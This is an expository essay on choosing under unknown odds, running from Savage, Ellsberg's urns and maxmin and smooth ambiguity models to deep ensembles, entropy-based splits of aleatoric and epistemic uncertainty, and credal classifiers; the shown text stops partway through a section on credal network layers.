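# Uncertainty as sets of probabilities, and how trained AI systems choose when the odds are unknown

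## Known odds, unknown odds and sets of probabilities

Decision theorists divide uncertainty into two kinds. Under *risk*, an agent knows the probabilities of the outcomes, as in roulette. Under *ambiguity*, it knows them only in part or not at all, as with an untried drug or an urn whose contents nobody has counted. The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in 1921, but many of his readers doubted that it made any difference to behaviour, since an agent can guess a probability and act as though it were known. An agent that does this consistently turns all ambiguity into risk. The alternative is to use a set of probabilities instead of a single guess.

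The same alternatives arise in machine learning, where a classifier can output one probability or a range of them. A language model choosing between a bet at known odds and a bet at unknown odds may or may not treat the two alike. Research on both topics uses terms from an older debate among economists, statisticians and philosophers.

### Subjective expected utility

The standard theory with a single probability is Leonard Savage's, from 1954. It starts from a set of states of the world, exactly one of which is true, and a set of acts, each of which yields some outcome in every state. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain this with a horse race: the states are the possible winners, an act is a bet, and the outcome is the payoff. An agent that maximises *subjective expected utility* has a probability p(s) for each state and a utility u for each outcome, and it ranks an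 act f by the sum

V(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)).

Such an agent's *prior* is its distribution before it sees the data at hand. A *single-prior agent* has one prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility under the resulting distribution.

Savage listed conditions on preferences between acts and proved that anyone whose preferences meet them chooses as if maximising this sum for some p and u. He did not assume that people have such probabilities in mind. An observer can therefore infer a person's beliefs from their bets. For example, someone who would rather have a $100 prize depend on horse A winning than on horse B winning must give A the higher probability.

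The condition that matters most in what follows is the *sure-thing principle*: if two acts pay the same in some state, the amount they pay there should not affect the choice between them. For example, someone might prefer a bet on horse A to a bet on horse B when both pay nothing if horse C wins. If both bets are changed to pay $100 if C wins, that person should still prefer A, because C's term appears in both sums and cancels. Savage illustrated the principle with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican won the next election, would also buy it if the Democrat won, and so should buy it without waiting. The example does not quite fit the axiom because, as Pawitan and Lee point out, the businessman compares two acts and the axiom involves four.

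### Two urns and three colours

Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described bets that many people rank in a way no single p can reproduce.

In the two-urn problem, each urn holds 100 balls, each red or black. One urn has exactly 50 of each colour, and the other may have any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is the chosen colour and nothing otherwise. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred the urn with known contents whether they were betting on red or black.

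Let the utility of $100 be 1 and the utility of $0 be 0, and let q be the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red implies that q is below 0.5, and also preferring it for a bet on black implies that 1 − q is below 0.5. Two numbers below 0.5 cannot sum to 1, so no value of q fits both preferences. Risk aversion cannot explain them either, because with only two prizes the shape of the utility function does not affect the choice.

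Either preference alone is consistent with a single value of q. Someone who suspects that the unknown urn is mostly black might set q at 0.3 and avoid betting on red there. That is a *pessimistic single prior*, one distribution that gives the winning outcome of the unknown option a low probability. The same person should then prefer to bet on black from the unknown urn, which wins with probability 0.7. The two preferences are contradictory only when held together, and only if both are strict, because an agent with q at exactly 0.5 is indifferent and may choose the known urn both times out of habit. Ellsberg's answer to the concern about ties was that many subjects still preferred to bet on red from the known urn when its mix fell to 49 red and 51 black.

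The argument also assumes that the urn's contents do not depend on the bet. If the subject thinks the experimenter will fill the urn after hearing which colour the subject has bet on, the subject can consistently expect a low chance of winning on either colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports a version of this explanation from the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who trace the pattern to a habit of distrusting anyone who offers a bet. Later urn designs are meant to rule out this explanation.

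The three-colour problem needs only one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, the first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, and hence b > r, which contradicts the first. The two preferences together violate the sure-thing principle, since yellow pays the same within each pair and so should not affect the choice. Bets I and IV are still attractive because their chances of winning are known to be 1/3 and 2/3, while the chance of winning bet II could be anything from 0 to 2/3 and that of bet III anything from 1/3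 to 1.

*Ambiguity aversion* means preferring known odds to unknown odds in a pattern that no single prior can produce. A small minority of Ellsberg's respondents instead preferred the unknown urn for both colours. *Ambiguity neutrality* means treating an unknown probability as if it were known and equal to one's best estimate. How common each attitude is among people remains an open question. Ellsberg collected his answers informally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pattern robust in many later experiments but cites others in which it is rarer than commonly thought. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility under unknown odds as under known ones.

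### Credal sets and three ways to choose with them

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of uncertainty. It is usually convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. When evidence arrives, each member updates separately by Bayes' rule.

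For the three-colour urn, every member of the natural credal set gives red a probability of 1/3, but the members differ in how they split the other 2/3 between black and yellow. Across the set, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3, as does the probability of yellow. Such intervals are convenient summaries, but they lose information. These two don't show that the probabilities of black and yellow sum to 2/3 in every member, the fact that makes bet IV unambiguous.

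Suppose a bet pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, the event's probability lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and utility equals the payoff. The credal set does not settle whether this bet is better than a known 0.5 chance of the same prize, because the bet has higher expected utility under some probabilities in the set and lower under others. An agent could leave the two options unranked, but it needs a rule if it has to choose between them.

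**Maxmin.** Under the maxmin rule the agent works out the expected utility of each option under every distribution in the set, keeps the lowest figure, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

Here C is the credal set and E_P is the expectation under the distribution P. The bet is worth 0.3, so the agent takes the known 0.5. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, published as an article in 1989) proves exactly which preferences this rule describes. It weakens the usual independence condition, so that the ranking of two acts must stay the same when both are mixed with the same constant act, but can change when both are mixed with an act that isn't constant. It also adds uncertainty aversion, the condition that an agent who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least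 as much as either. A mixture can be better because it hedges. A bet on the event and a bet against it are each worth 0.3 under maxmin, but if a fair coin decides which of the two the agent holds, the agent wins with probability 0.5 whatever the event's true probability is.

**Weighted best and worst case.** Maxmin uses only the worst member of the set. A milder rule, which economists call α-maxmin, gives weight a to the worst case and 1 − a to the best. It goes back to Leonid Hurwicz. Under this rule the bet is worth 0.3a + 0.7(1 − a), or 0.7 − 0.4a. With a = 1 the rule is the same as maxmin. With a = 0.75 the bet is worth 0.4, with a = 0.5 it is worth 0.5, and with a below 0.5 the agent prefers the unknown odds. Ellsberg proposed a similar rule that combines the worst case with the agent's best estimate instead of the best case. If the best estimate is 0.5 and gets a quarter of the weight,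 the bet is worth 0.35.

**The smooth model.** The rule of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, uses every candidate distribution, and it needs an extra ingredient: a second-order probability μ, which records how plausible the agent finds each candidate. The agent computes the expected utility of an act under each candidate π, passes the result through an increasing function φ, and averages using μ:

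V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ].

If φ is a straight line, the two layers reduce to one average and the agent behaves as if it had a single prior. If φ is concave, so that its slope falls as expected utility rises, a drop in expected utility lowers the agent's valuation more than an equal rise increases it, and the agent is ambiguity-averse.

In the example, suppose that μ puts half its weight on 0.3 and half on 0.7, and take φ(x) = −e^(−kx)/k, the form that Klibanoff and colleagues derive for constant ambiguity aversion. The bet is then as good as a known chance of about 0.41 when k = 5 and about 0.33 when k = 20. As k grows without limit, this equivalent chance approaches 0.3, the maxmin value.

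The next table adds the bet *against* the event, which also has a probability of winning between 0.3 and 0.7. Each entry is the known chance of winning that the agent would find as good as the bet.

| Agent | Bet on the event | Bet against it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Pessimistic single prior at 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Maxmin | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
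| Weighted, a = 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Smooth, k = 5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

The sum distinguishes the pessimist from the maxmin agent, which the bet on the event alone cannot do. The sum is 1 under any single prior, and a sum below 1 is the Ellsberg pattern in numerical form.

### Representation, attitude and choice

The smooth model separates an agent's beliefs from its attitude to ambiguity. The candidate distributions and μ represent the beliefs, φ represents the attitude, and the agent's choice follows from both. The maxmin rule does not make this separation. Klibanoff and colleagues object that when one agent's set is larger than another's, the first agent may have less information, dislike ambiguity more, or both.

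Under the weighted rule, agents with different beliefs and attitudes can value both bets identically. An agent whose set runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and which looks only at the worst case, values both bets at 0.3. So does an agent whose set runs from 0 to 1 and which puts weight 0.7 on the worst case. A third agent, with the narrower set and equal weights on best and worst, values both bets at 0.5, as would an agent with a single prior of 0.5. In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002) infer the set from choices alone, and they accept that they will therefore attribute no perception of ambiguity to an agent that notices ambiguity but disregards it.

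Inferring beliefs from choices can also go wrong because the probability a subject appears to assign to an event can depend on the bet offered. Under Ellsberg's rule, with a quarter of the weight on the best estimate, a subject considering the bet on black in the three-colour problem acts as if black had probability 1/12. Offered the bet on red or yellow, the same subject acts as if black had probability 7/12, although the urn has not changed. Ellsberg called this person conservative rather than pessimistic, because the subject does not expect the worst but chooses as though it were somewhat more likely than the best estimate implies.

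A choice may not even reveal a preference. Helzner (2026), in *From Insurance to Urns*, describes the philosopher Isaac Levi's reading of the Ellsberg choices, in which the subject has no settled ranking of the two bets but has to pick one. Helzner also gave urn gambles to language models, but he says this study does not test ambiguity aversion because the model he fitted to their choices assumes one probability per outcome.

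Researchers disagree about whether sensitivity to ambiguity is rational. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that under weak assumptions any agent with the Ellsberg pattern will, in some sequence of choices, pay to avoid learning a fact, and so give up something it could have kept and get nothing in return. They grant that there are many objections to inferring that an agent is irrational because it can be exploited. Ellsberg saw no obvious reason to think that people with this pattern do worse in the long run, and he thought it out of the question to dismiss their behaviour summarily as irrational.

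### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers more often distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More data could reduce only the epistemic kind. Ellsberg's unknown urn involves both. Uncertainty about its composition is epistemic, and repeated draws with replacement would remove it. Uncertainty about the next ball is partly aleatoric, because even a person who knew the composition could not say which ball comes next.

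A bet can involve epistemic uncertainty and still be a matter of risk rather than ambiguity. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an urn of 100 balls gets 30 red balls or 70, and nobody has seen the result. There is epistemic uncertainty about the contents, but the bet is a matter of risk because the chance of drawing red is known to be 0.5.

The coin-filled urn also shows how the two parts add up. Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, splits the variance of a win-or-lose bet into the average variance given each possible probability P and the variance of P itself:

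Var(Y) = E[P(1 − P)] + Var(P) = m(1 − m).

Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and m is the mean of P. For the coin-filled urn, the first term is 0.21 and the second is 0.04, which makes 0.25. For an urn with exactly 50 red balls, the terms are 0.25 and 0, which makes the same total. An agent that merely dislikes variance therefore has no reason to avoid the urn it knows less about. Whelan says this surprises people, perhaps because uncertainty about the mean of a bell curve does widen it, and he suggests that some apparent ambiguity aversion may be a mistake about variance.

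If the first ball drawn is red and is returned to the urn, the chance that the second is also red stays at 0.5 for the 50–50 urn. For the coin-filled urn it rises to 0.58, because the first red ball is evidence that the urn holds 70 red balls. The correct forecast for the first draw is 0.5 for both urns, so it doesn't show which forecast the first ball will change.

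## Measuring disagreement with deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

A neural network that classifies skin lesions outputs a probability for each diagnosis. It might output 0.5 for malignancy because half of similar-looking lesions are malignant, or because the training data held nothing similar, much as the 50–50 urn and the coin-filled one both get a forecast of 0.5. Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks produce many predictions for the same lesion, and researchers use the disagreement among them to tell these two explanations apart.

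### How one input gets many predictions

A *deep ensemble* is a group of networks that share an architecture and a training set but start from different random weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as an easier alternative to Bayesian methods. The procedure is short:

1. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a network gets its best expected score by outputting the true probabilities. The usual log loss qualifies.
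2. Draw random starting weights for each of M networks. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
4. Run the new input through all M networks and average their probabilities with equal weights.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, drawn with replacement, but this made performance worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The standard method therefore uses the full dataset for every network, and the networks differ only because of their starting weights and the order of the data.

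A *Bayesian neural network* starts from a prior p(w) over the network's weights w. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior p(w | D) given the training data D, and the prediction for an input x averages over every possible setting of the weights:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. Practitioners instead draw M settings of the weights from an approximate posterior and average the M predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, survey the approximations. *Variational inference* searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. The family typically uses an independent bell curve for each weight, which doubles the number of quantities to learn. The *Laplace approximation* trains one network normally and then fits a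 bell curve around its final weights. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* takes a long random walk through the space of weights, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It approximates the posterior most closely of these methods but requires the most computation.

*Monte Carlo dropout* takes less compute to train than a deep ensemble because it needs only one network. Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random subset of units at each training step. If dropout stays on at prediction time, running the same input M times gives M different predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted the Bayesian interpretation of this method because a posterior has to depend on the training data, and practitioners often fix the dropout rate without using the data.

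### Splitting the entropy

All these methods end with a list of predictions p₁, …, p_M and their average p̄. The usual way to summarise the list relies on *Shannon entropy*, H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, where k runs over the classes. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I.

The left side stands for total uncertainty. The members' mean entropy stands for aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder I, the *mutual information* between the outcome and the member's identity, stands for epistemic uncertainty. If exactly one member were right and each were equally likely to be, the mutual information would be the expected drop in uncertainty about the outcome from learning which member was right.

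Suppose three ensemble members give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The members' entropies are 0.469, 1 and 0.469 bits, with a mean of 0.646. Subtracting this mean from the total gives mutual information of about 0.35 bits. If all three members instead give 0.5, the average and total entropy are the same, but the mean entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero.

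| Predictions | Average | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3, 0.7 (the coin-filled urn) | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

It is easy to average the members' entropies by mistake when calculating the total, which gives 0.65 in the last row and hides the disagreement. It is also easy to mistake nats for bits, because many programs use natural logarithms and so give the answer in nats, where 0.35 bits is 0.25 nats.

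The middle row also shows that mutual information does not measure ambiguity. The coin-filled urn is a case of risk, yet its mutual information is above zero. Calculating mutual information requires a weight for every member, and those weights determine the overall probability.

### What disagreement does to a bet

Suppose a system values bets using the average prediction of an ensemble whose three members give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A bet that pays 1 if the event happens is worth 0.5, and so is the bet against it. Both bets would have the same value if all three members predicted 0.5. Valuing the bet under each member and averaging the results also gives 0.5, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. The values of the two bets sum to 1, as they do under any single prior, so the system shows no ambiguity aversion. Measuring the disagreement changes this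 only if a later step uses the measurement.

That step would have to be a different decision rule applied to the same network. Under the smooth model with k = 5 and equal weight on each member, each bet is worth as much as one with a known chance of winning of about 0.29, and the sum falls to 0.58. Under the maxmin rule, with the three predictions treated as the corners of a credal set, each bet is worth 0.1.

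Disagreement can still matter to a single-prior agent that expects to choose again. If the three predictions are equally plausible hypotheses about a fixed chance, one win changes their weights to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07 and raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.71. If all three members predict 0.5, a win changes neither the weights nor the forecast. An agent with many rounds ahead therefore has a reason to try, rather than avoid, the option its members disagree about.

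### Inputs unlike the training data

Disagreement would be most useful on inputs that differ from the training data, where a single network can be confidently wrong. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their ensembles' predictions were more uncertain on examples from unfamiliar datasets. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) then ran a large benchmark comparing the accuracy and calibration of Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods under such shifts in the data. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. Jain and Bates (2025) review this work and a later study in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, and report that ensembles were well calibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

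Calibration, however, is a property of the average prediction, so good calibration does not validate the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) tested the split directly in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons, which belonged to neither class. A sensible measure should count the extra uncertainty as epistemic. With a Laplace approximation, almost all of the increase was epistemic, but with a deep ensemble both parts rose. For the same task and polygons, total uncertainty was also about five times as high with the Laplace approximation as with the ensemble.

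In another experiment, Wimmer and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits and everyday objects to a tenth of their original resolution, about 3 × 3 pixels. The ensembles' accuracy fell sharply, while their mutual information stayed nearly constant and very low. The low mutual information is partly justified, because shrinking an image destroys information that more training images would not restore. But they had expected some rise, because noisier data make the boundary between classes harder to learn.

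### How close ensembles come to a sampled posterior

An ensemble never computes a posterior, but its predictions can be compared with those of a real one. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) built the reference for this comparison using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that simulates a particle sliding over the posterior surface. They ran it on 512 specialised processors, mainly for a 20-layer image classifier and a small network that classified film reviews. One sample from the posterior could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

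They checked whether the walks had explored enough by comparing the spread of predictions within one walk to the spread across several. The two nearly matched for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on images and 98% on reviews. Some individual weights failed the same check badly, but many settings of the weights give the same predictions, so this failure matters less than it seems.

The predictions of deep ensembles were about as close to this reference as those of a standard sampling method that takes little compute. They were also closer than those of standard variational inference, even though variational inference is designed to approximate the posterior and ensembles are not. Ensemble predictions still differed distinctly from the reference, and the sampled posterior could perform significantly better. However, matching the posterior closely does not guarantee reliability. The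 carefully sampled networks were good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but generalised surprisingly poorly when the data shifted.

Jain and Bates approached the question without assuming a prior. They proved that one can estimate the Bayesian mutual information by retraining a model on many randomly reweighted copies of its data, a version of the statistical technique called the bootstrap. For a neural network, the estimate has two parts. One is disagreement between random seeds on the same copy of the data, and the other is disagreement between copies after averaging over seeds. A deep ensemble measures only something like the first. To see how much it leaves out, Jain and Bates trained an ensemble on the full data and another on each reweighted copy, for four tasks:

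| Task | Data part relative to seed part | Ensemble estimate relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC (skin lesions, 900 training images) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The first two columns are slopes of fitted lines, which imply that seeds account for roughly 65 to 83% of the bootstrap estimate and that ensembles recover most of that part. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles succeed because they capture the larger component of a sound estimate.

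The proof supports this conclusion less than it appears to. It assumes that the model can represent the truth, that the data determine its parameters uniquely, and that training finds the best fit to each copy of the data. Under those assumptions, the random seed should make no difference. The theorem therefore does not show that variation between seeds, which dominates in the experiments, tracks Bayesian uncertainty. Jain and Bates call correct specification and identifiable parameters tenuous assumptions for deep networks.

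### When the members stop disagreeing

If disagreement comes mostly from the training procedure, changing the procedure can remove the disagreement without reducing the ignorance. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, demonstrated this first with groups of networks. He divided 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into equal groups, with group sizes from 1 to 12, then averaged the predictions within each group and measured disagreement between the groups. On photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen, disagreement shrank as the groups grew, and it became a slightly worse signal for telling those photographs from familiar ones.

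If six members, two each at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, are split into two groups with one of each, both groups average 0.5. The mutual information between groups is then zero, and all 0.35 bits are within the groups. With random groups, this happens gradually as the groups grow, because each group's average approaches the average of all possible networks.

Kirsch suggests that one wide network may act as such a group, since its layers average over many units. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information fell as he widened the networks, while accuracy stayed about the same. He also searched one of the widest networks for ten sub-networks that performed well on the training data but differed as much as possible. They disagreed almost as much as a full ensemble of the same width. This fits his explanation but, as he acknowledges, doesn't prove it, because a search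 that rewards diversity may create some of the diversity it finds. The fall in mutual information did not always hurt detection. On the digit task, wider networks were slightly better at detecting images of clothing as unfamiliar. When every score falls, a monitor that only ranks inputs can still work, but one with a fixed alarm threshold will miss inputs it should flag.

A sharper test needs a problem with a known answer. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, built one around a hidden fair coin. A label has probability 0.1 or 0.9 depending on how the coin lands, and the data available for predicting the label carry no information about the coin. The two possibilities should therefore get equal weight, which makes the true mutual information 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks with log loss. As the training budget rose from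 10 to 30,000, their measured mutual information fell from 0.231 nats to 0.00035, while the true value stayed the same.

Disagreement fell because the members were trained well. Over many instances of the problem, with a fresh coin each time, the prediction with the lowest expected log loss is 0.5, the average of 0.1 and 0.9. Every member learned to output 0.5, so there was no disagreement left to measure. A faithful sample from the posterior would have had half its members at 0.1 and half at 0.9. This is relevant to language models because Young's theorem covers networks that learn to predict across many tasks, including those that adapt to examples in a prompt.

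Disagreement between ensemble members can also be too large. Young analysed linear models with more weights than data points, where training leaves some combinations of the weights at their random starting values. Doubling the scale of the starting weights therefore quadruples the variance of the ensemble's predictions on inputs where the predictions depend on those combinations. In a simulation with 60 weights, 20 data points and 256 members, the measured variance differed from the theoretical value by a median of 1.9%. It matched the correct Bayesian variance only when the starting weights had the same scale as the prior.

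Anyone who uses an ensemble to decide which inputs are uncertain can therefore run an easy check by retraining it with a different starting scale, width and training length and seeing whether the same inputs still rank highest. If the ranking changes with these settings, it is weak evidence about the inputs. A stable ranking is more reassuring, but it would not rule out the collapse in the hidden-coin problem, where all members converge on the same answer.

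### Is mutual information the right measure?

Wimmer and colleagues object to mutual information as a measure of ignorance, even when the posterior is sampled perfectly. Consider a learner that regards every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, a common way to represent knowing nothing. Its mutual information is 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits of its uncertainty count as aleatoric. A second learner is sure that the probability is either 0 or 1 and considers both equally likely. Its mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum, although it has ruled out every probability in between. By this measure, even the three members at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have more epistemic uncertainty than the first learner.

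The score also depends on where the belief lies. A belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 scores 0.04 bits and one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85 scores 0.08, although both ranges are equally wide. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses. They also object to adding the two parts. A learner that has seen no data cannot know how much chance the process involves, so its "aleatoric" figure is a guess. In their experiments this figure often started high and fell as the training set grew, although the noise in the data stayed the same.

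Kirsch defends the measure by arguing that it captures how much knowing the right parameters would reduce uncertainty about the prediction, and he cites studies in which it performed well against the alternatives. By that standard, the score for the learner facing a predetermined outcome is correct, since one observation would remove all uncertainty about the outcome. The dispute is partly about what "epistemic" should mean.

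Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, accept much of the criticism but still find mutual information useful. They treat it as an estimate of both how far uncertainty about predictions would fall with unlimited data and how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. In simple simulations with exact Bayesian updating, it was sometimes a very poor estimate of the first quantity but was closer on the second. This would explain why it works well for choosing which examples to label next. In their comparisons, it was better than total entropy for choosing examples, even where total entropy better estimated the reduction from unlimited data.

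They propose starting with the decision and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This gives the variance when the task is to guess a number under squared error, and entropy when it is to state probabilities under log loss. The same reasoning applies to bets. Suppose an agent can take either the bet with members at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 or a known 0.5 chance of the same prize. Learning which member is right would raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.63. If the alternative were a known chance of 0.95, the information would not help, since the agent would decline the bet whichever member was right, but the mutual information would still be 0.35 bits, as in the first case.

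Young objects to defining epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data could reduce. In a noiseless version of the hidden-coin problem, the coin completely determines the label, but only in a region with no training data. By the mutual-information measure, all the uncertainty about that label is epistemic. More data from the same source would not reduce it, but one observation from the region without training data would remove it. The definition therefore holds only if "more data" includes data of a different kind. Bickford Smith and colleagues also insist that a claim about reducible uncertainty must specify how the new data will be collected. So if a lesion classifier has high mutual information, more images from the same clinic might not reduce it.

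*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several other summaries of the same predictions across 14 benchmarks and six kinds of model, treating each group of predictions both as a distribution and as a credal set. Which treatment was better depended on the measure paired with it. A reported epistemic uncertainty therefore means little without the formula used to calculate it.

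### What is practical for a language model

Five independent training runs of a large language model cost five times as much as one, so almost no one can afford a full deep ensemble. An *adapter ensemble* is cheaper. The developer freezes the pretrained weights and trains several adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, on the same fine-tuning data from different random starts. Each adapter combined with the shared model is one member of the ensemble, and the entropy split applies to the members' probabilities for each possible answer.

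The closest evidence above is Jain and Bates's news task, in which they fine-tuned ten copies of one small pretrained language model. The ensemble ranked articles almost exactly as the seed part of the bootstrap estimate did. But the model had 14.5 million parameters, far fewer than current systems have, and it sorted articles into four topics. Members that share their pretraining also share its errors, so they can agree on a falsehood. Gillis and Trappenberg compared ensembles whose members share most of their weights with ensembles whose members share none, and found the strongest uncertainty estimates only in designs with no shared weights. If the fine-tuning data had nothing to do with gambles, the adapters may also disagree about an urn for reasons unrelated to its contents.

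People without access to a model's weights usually use *repeated sampling*, which means asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. Each answer is a random draw from the output distribution of one fixed set of weights. The counts estimate that distribution and its total entropy, but they can't measure disagreement between ensemble members, because there is only one member. Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.5 for the next ball from either of Ellsberg's two urns. A hundred samples for each urn will include about 50 reds, so the counts don't show which urn's contents are known.

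The counts also depend on the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the output distribution before sampling. If a model answers with a single word and chooses the known urn with probability 0.60 at temperature 1, it will choose that urn with probability 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0.55 at temperature 2. The model has the same information about the urns at each temperature, so a tester who reads 69 choices out of 100 as a stronger preference than 60 would be mistaking an effect of the sampling setting for a difference in the model.

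Asking for a probability instead of a choice does not remove the problem. A model that reasons in writing might answer 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on three attempts, and the entropy formula would again give 0.35 bits. That figure measures how much the answer varies with the sampled chain of reasoning. It may be a useful warning that the answer is unstable, but it does not measure disagreement among the hypotheses that the data leave open. If the question is reworded between attempts, the figure also reflects sensitivity to phrasing, which is distinct from both.

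One fixed model can still carry information about epistemic uncertainty in its joint forecasts for several draws. Drawing a red ball first should raise the forecast probability of red on the second draw for the coin-filled urn, but not for the 50–50 one. A tester can look for this difference by putting the first draw in the prompt and asking about the second. Repeatedly sampling the first forecast cannot reveal it.

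## Classifiers that output sets of probabilities

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members leaves one probability for each class. A *credal classifier* skips the averaging and outputs a credal set, usually as a range of probabilities for each class. Suppose an ensemble's two members give classes A, B and C the probabilities (0.55, 0.38, 0.07) and (0.30, 0.45, 0.25). The average is (0.425, 0.415, 0.16), which puts A narrowly first. The ranges are 0.30 to 0.55 for A, 0.38 to 0.45 for B and 0.07 to 0.25 for C, and choosing a class from them requires a further rule.

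### Ways to build the set

Marco Zaffalon's naive credal classifier, from 2002, calculates ranges of probabilities from counts in the training data. An ordinary naive Bayes classifier estimates how common each class is and how common each feature is within each class, then multiplies the estimates as if the features were independent given the class. Zaffalon replaced each estimate with an interval. If n of N training cases have some property, the interval runs from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s), where s is a small constant, usually 1 or 2. With s = 2, 6 cases out of 10 give 0.50 to 0.67, and 600 out of 1,000 give 0.599 to 0.601. Training takes very little computation, and the width of each interval depends only on the amount of data. A neural network has no such counts because it has to generalise across inputs that never repeat.

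The most direct way to get a set from neural networks is the *credal wrapper*. It takes a finished deep ensemble and records the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class. It has no training objective of its own and takes the same compute as the ensemble. The resulting set, often called the *box*, contains every distribution whose probabilities all fall within these ranges. It is usually larger than the *convex hull*, which contains only the weighted averages of the members. In the example above, the box includes (0.37, 0.38, 0.25), which is not a weighted average of the two members.

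In a *credal deep ensemble*, each member outputs ranges itself, so its last layer has two outputs per class. Tolloso and Bacciu (2025), in *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, describe a layer of this kind. For each class it computes a midpoint and a half-width, which give a low score a^L and a high score a^U. The lower probability of class i sets its own low score against the high scores of all its rivals:

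lower_i = exp(a_i^L) / (exp(a_i^L) + Σ_{k≠i} exp(a_k^U)).

The formula for the upper probability swaps the two kinds of score. Training fits the upper bounds with the ordinary log loss and the lower bounds with a loss that gives more weight to the hardest examples.

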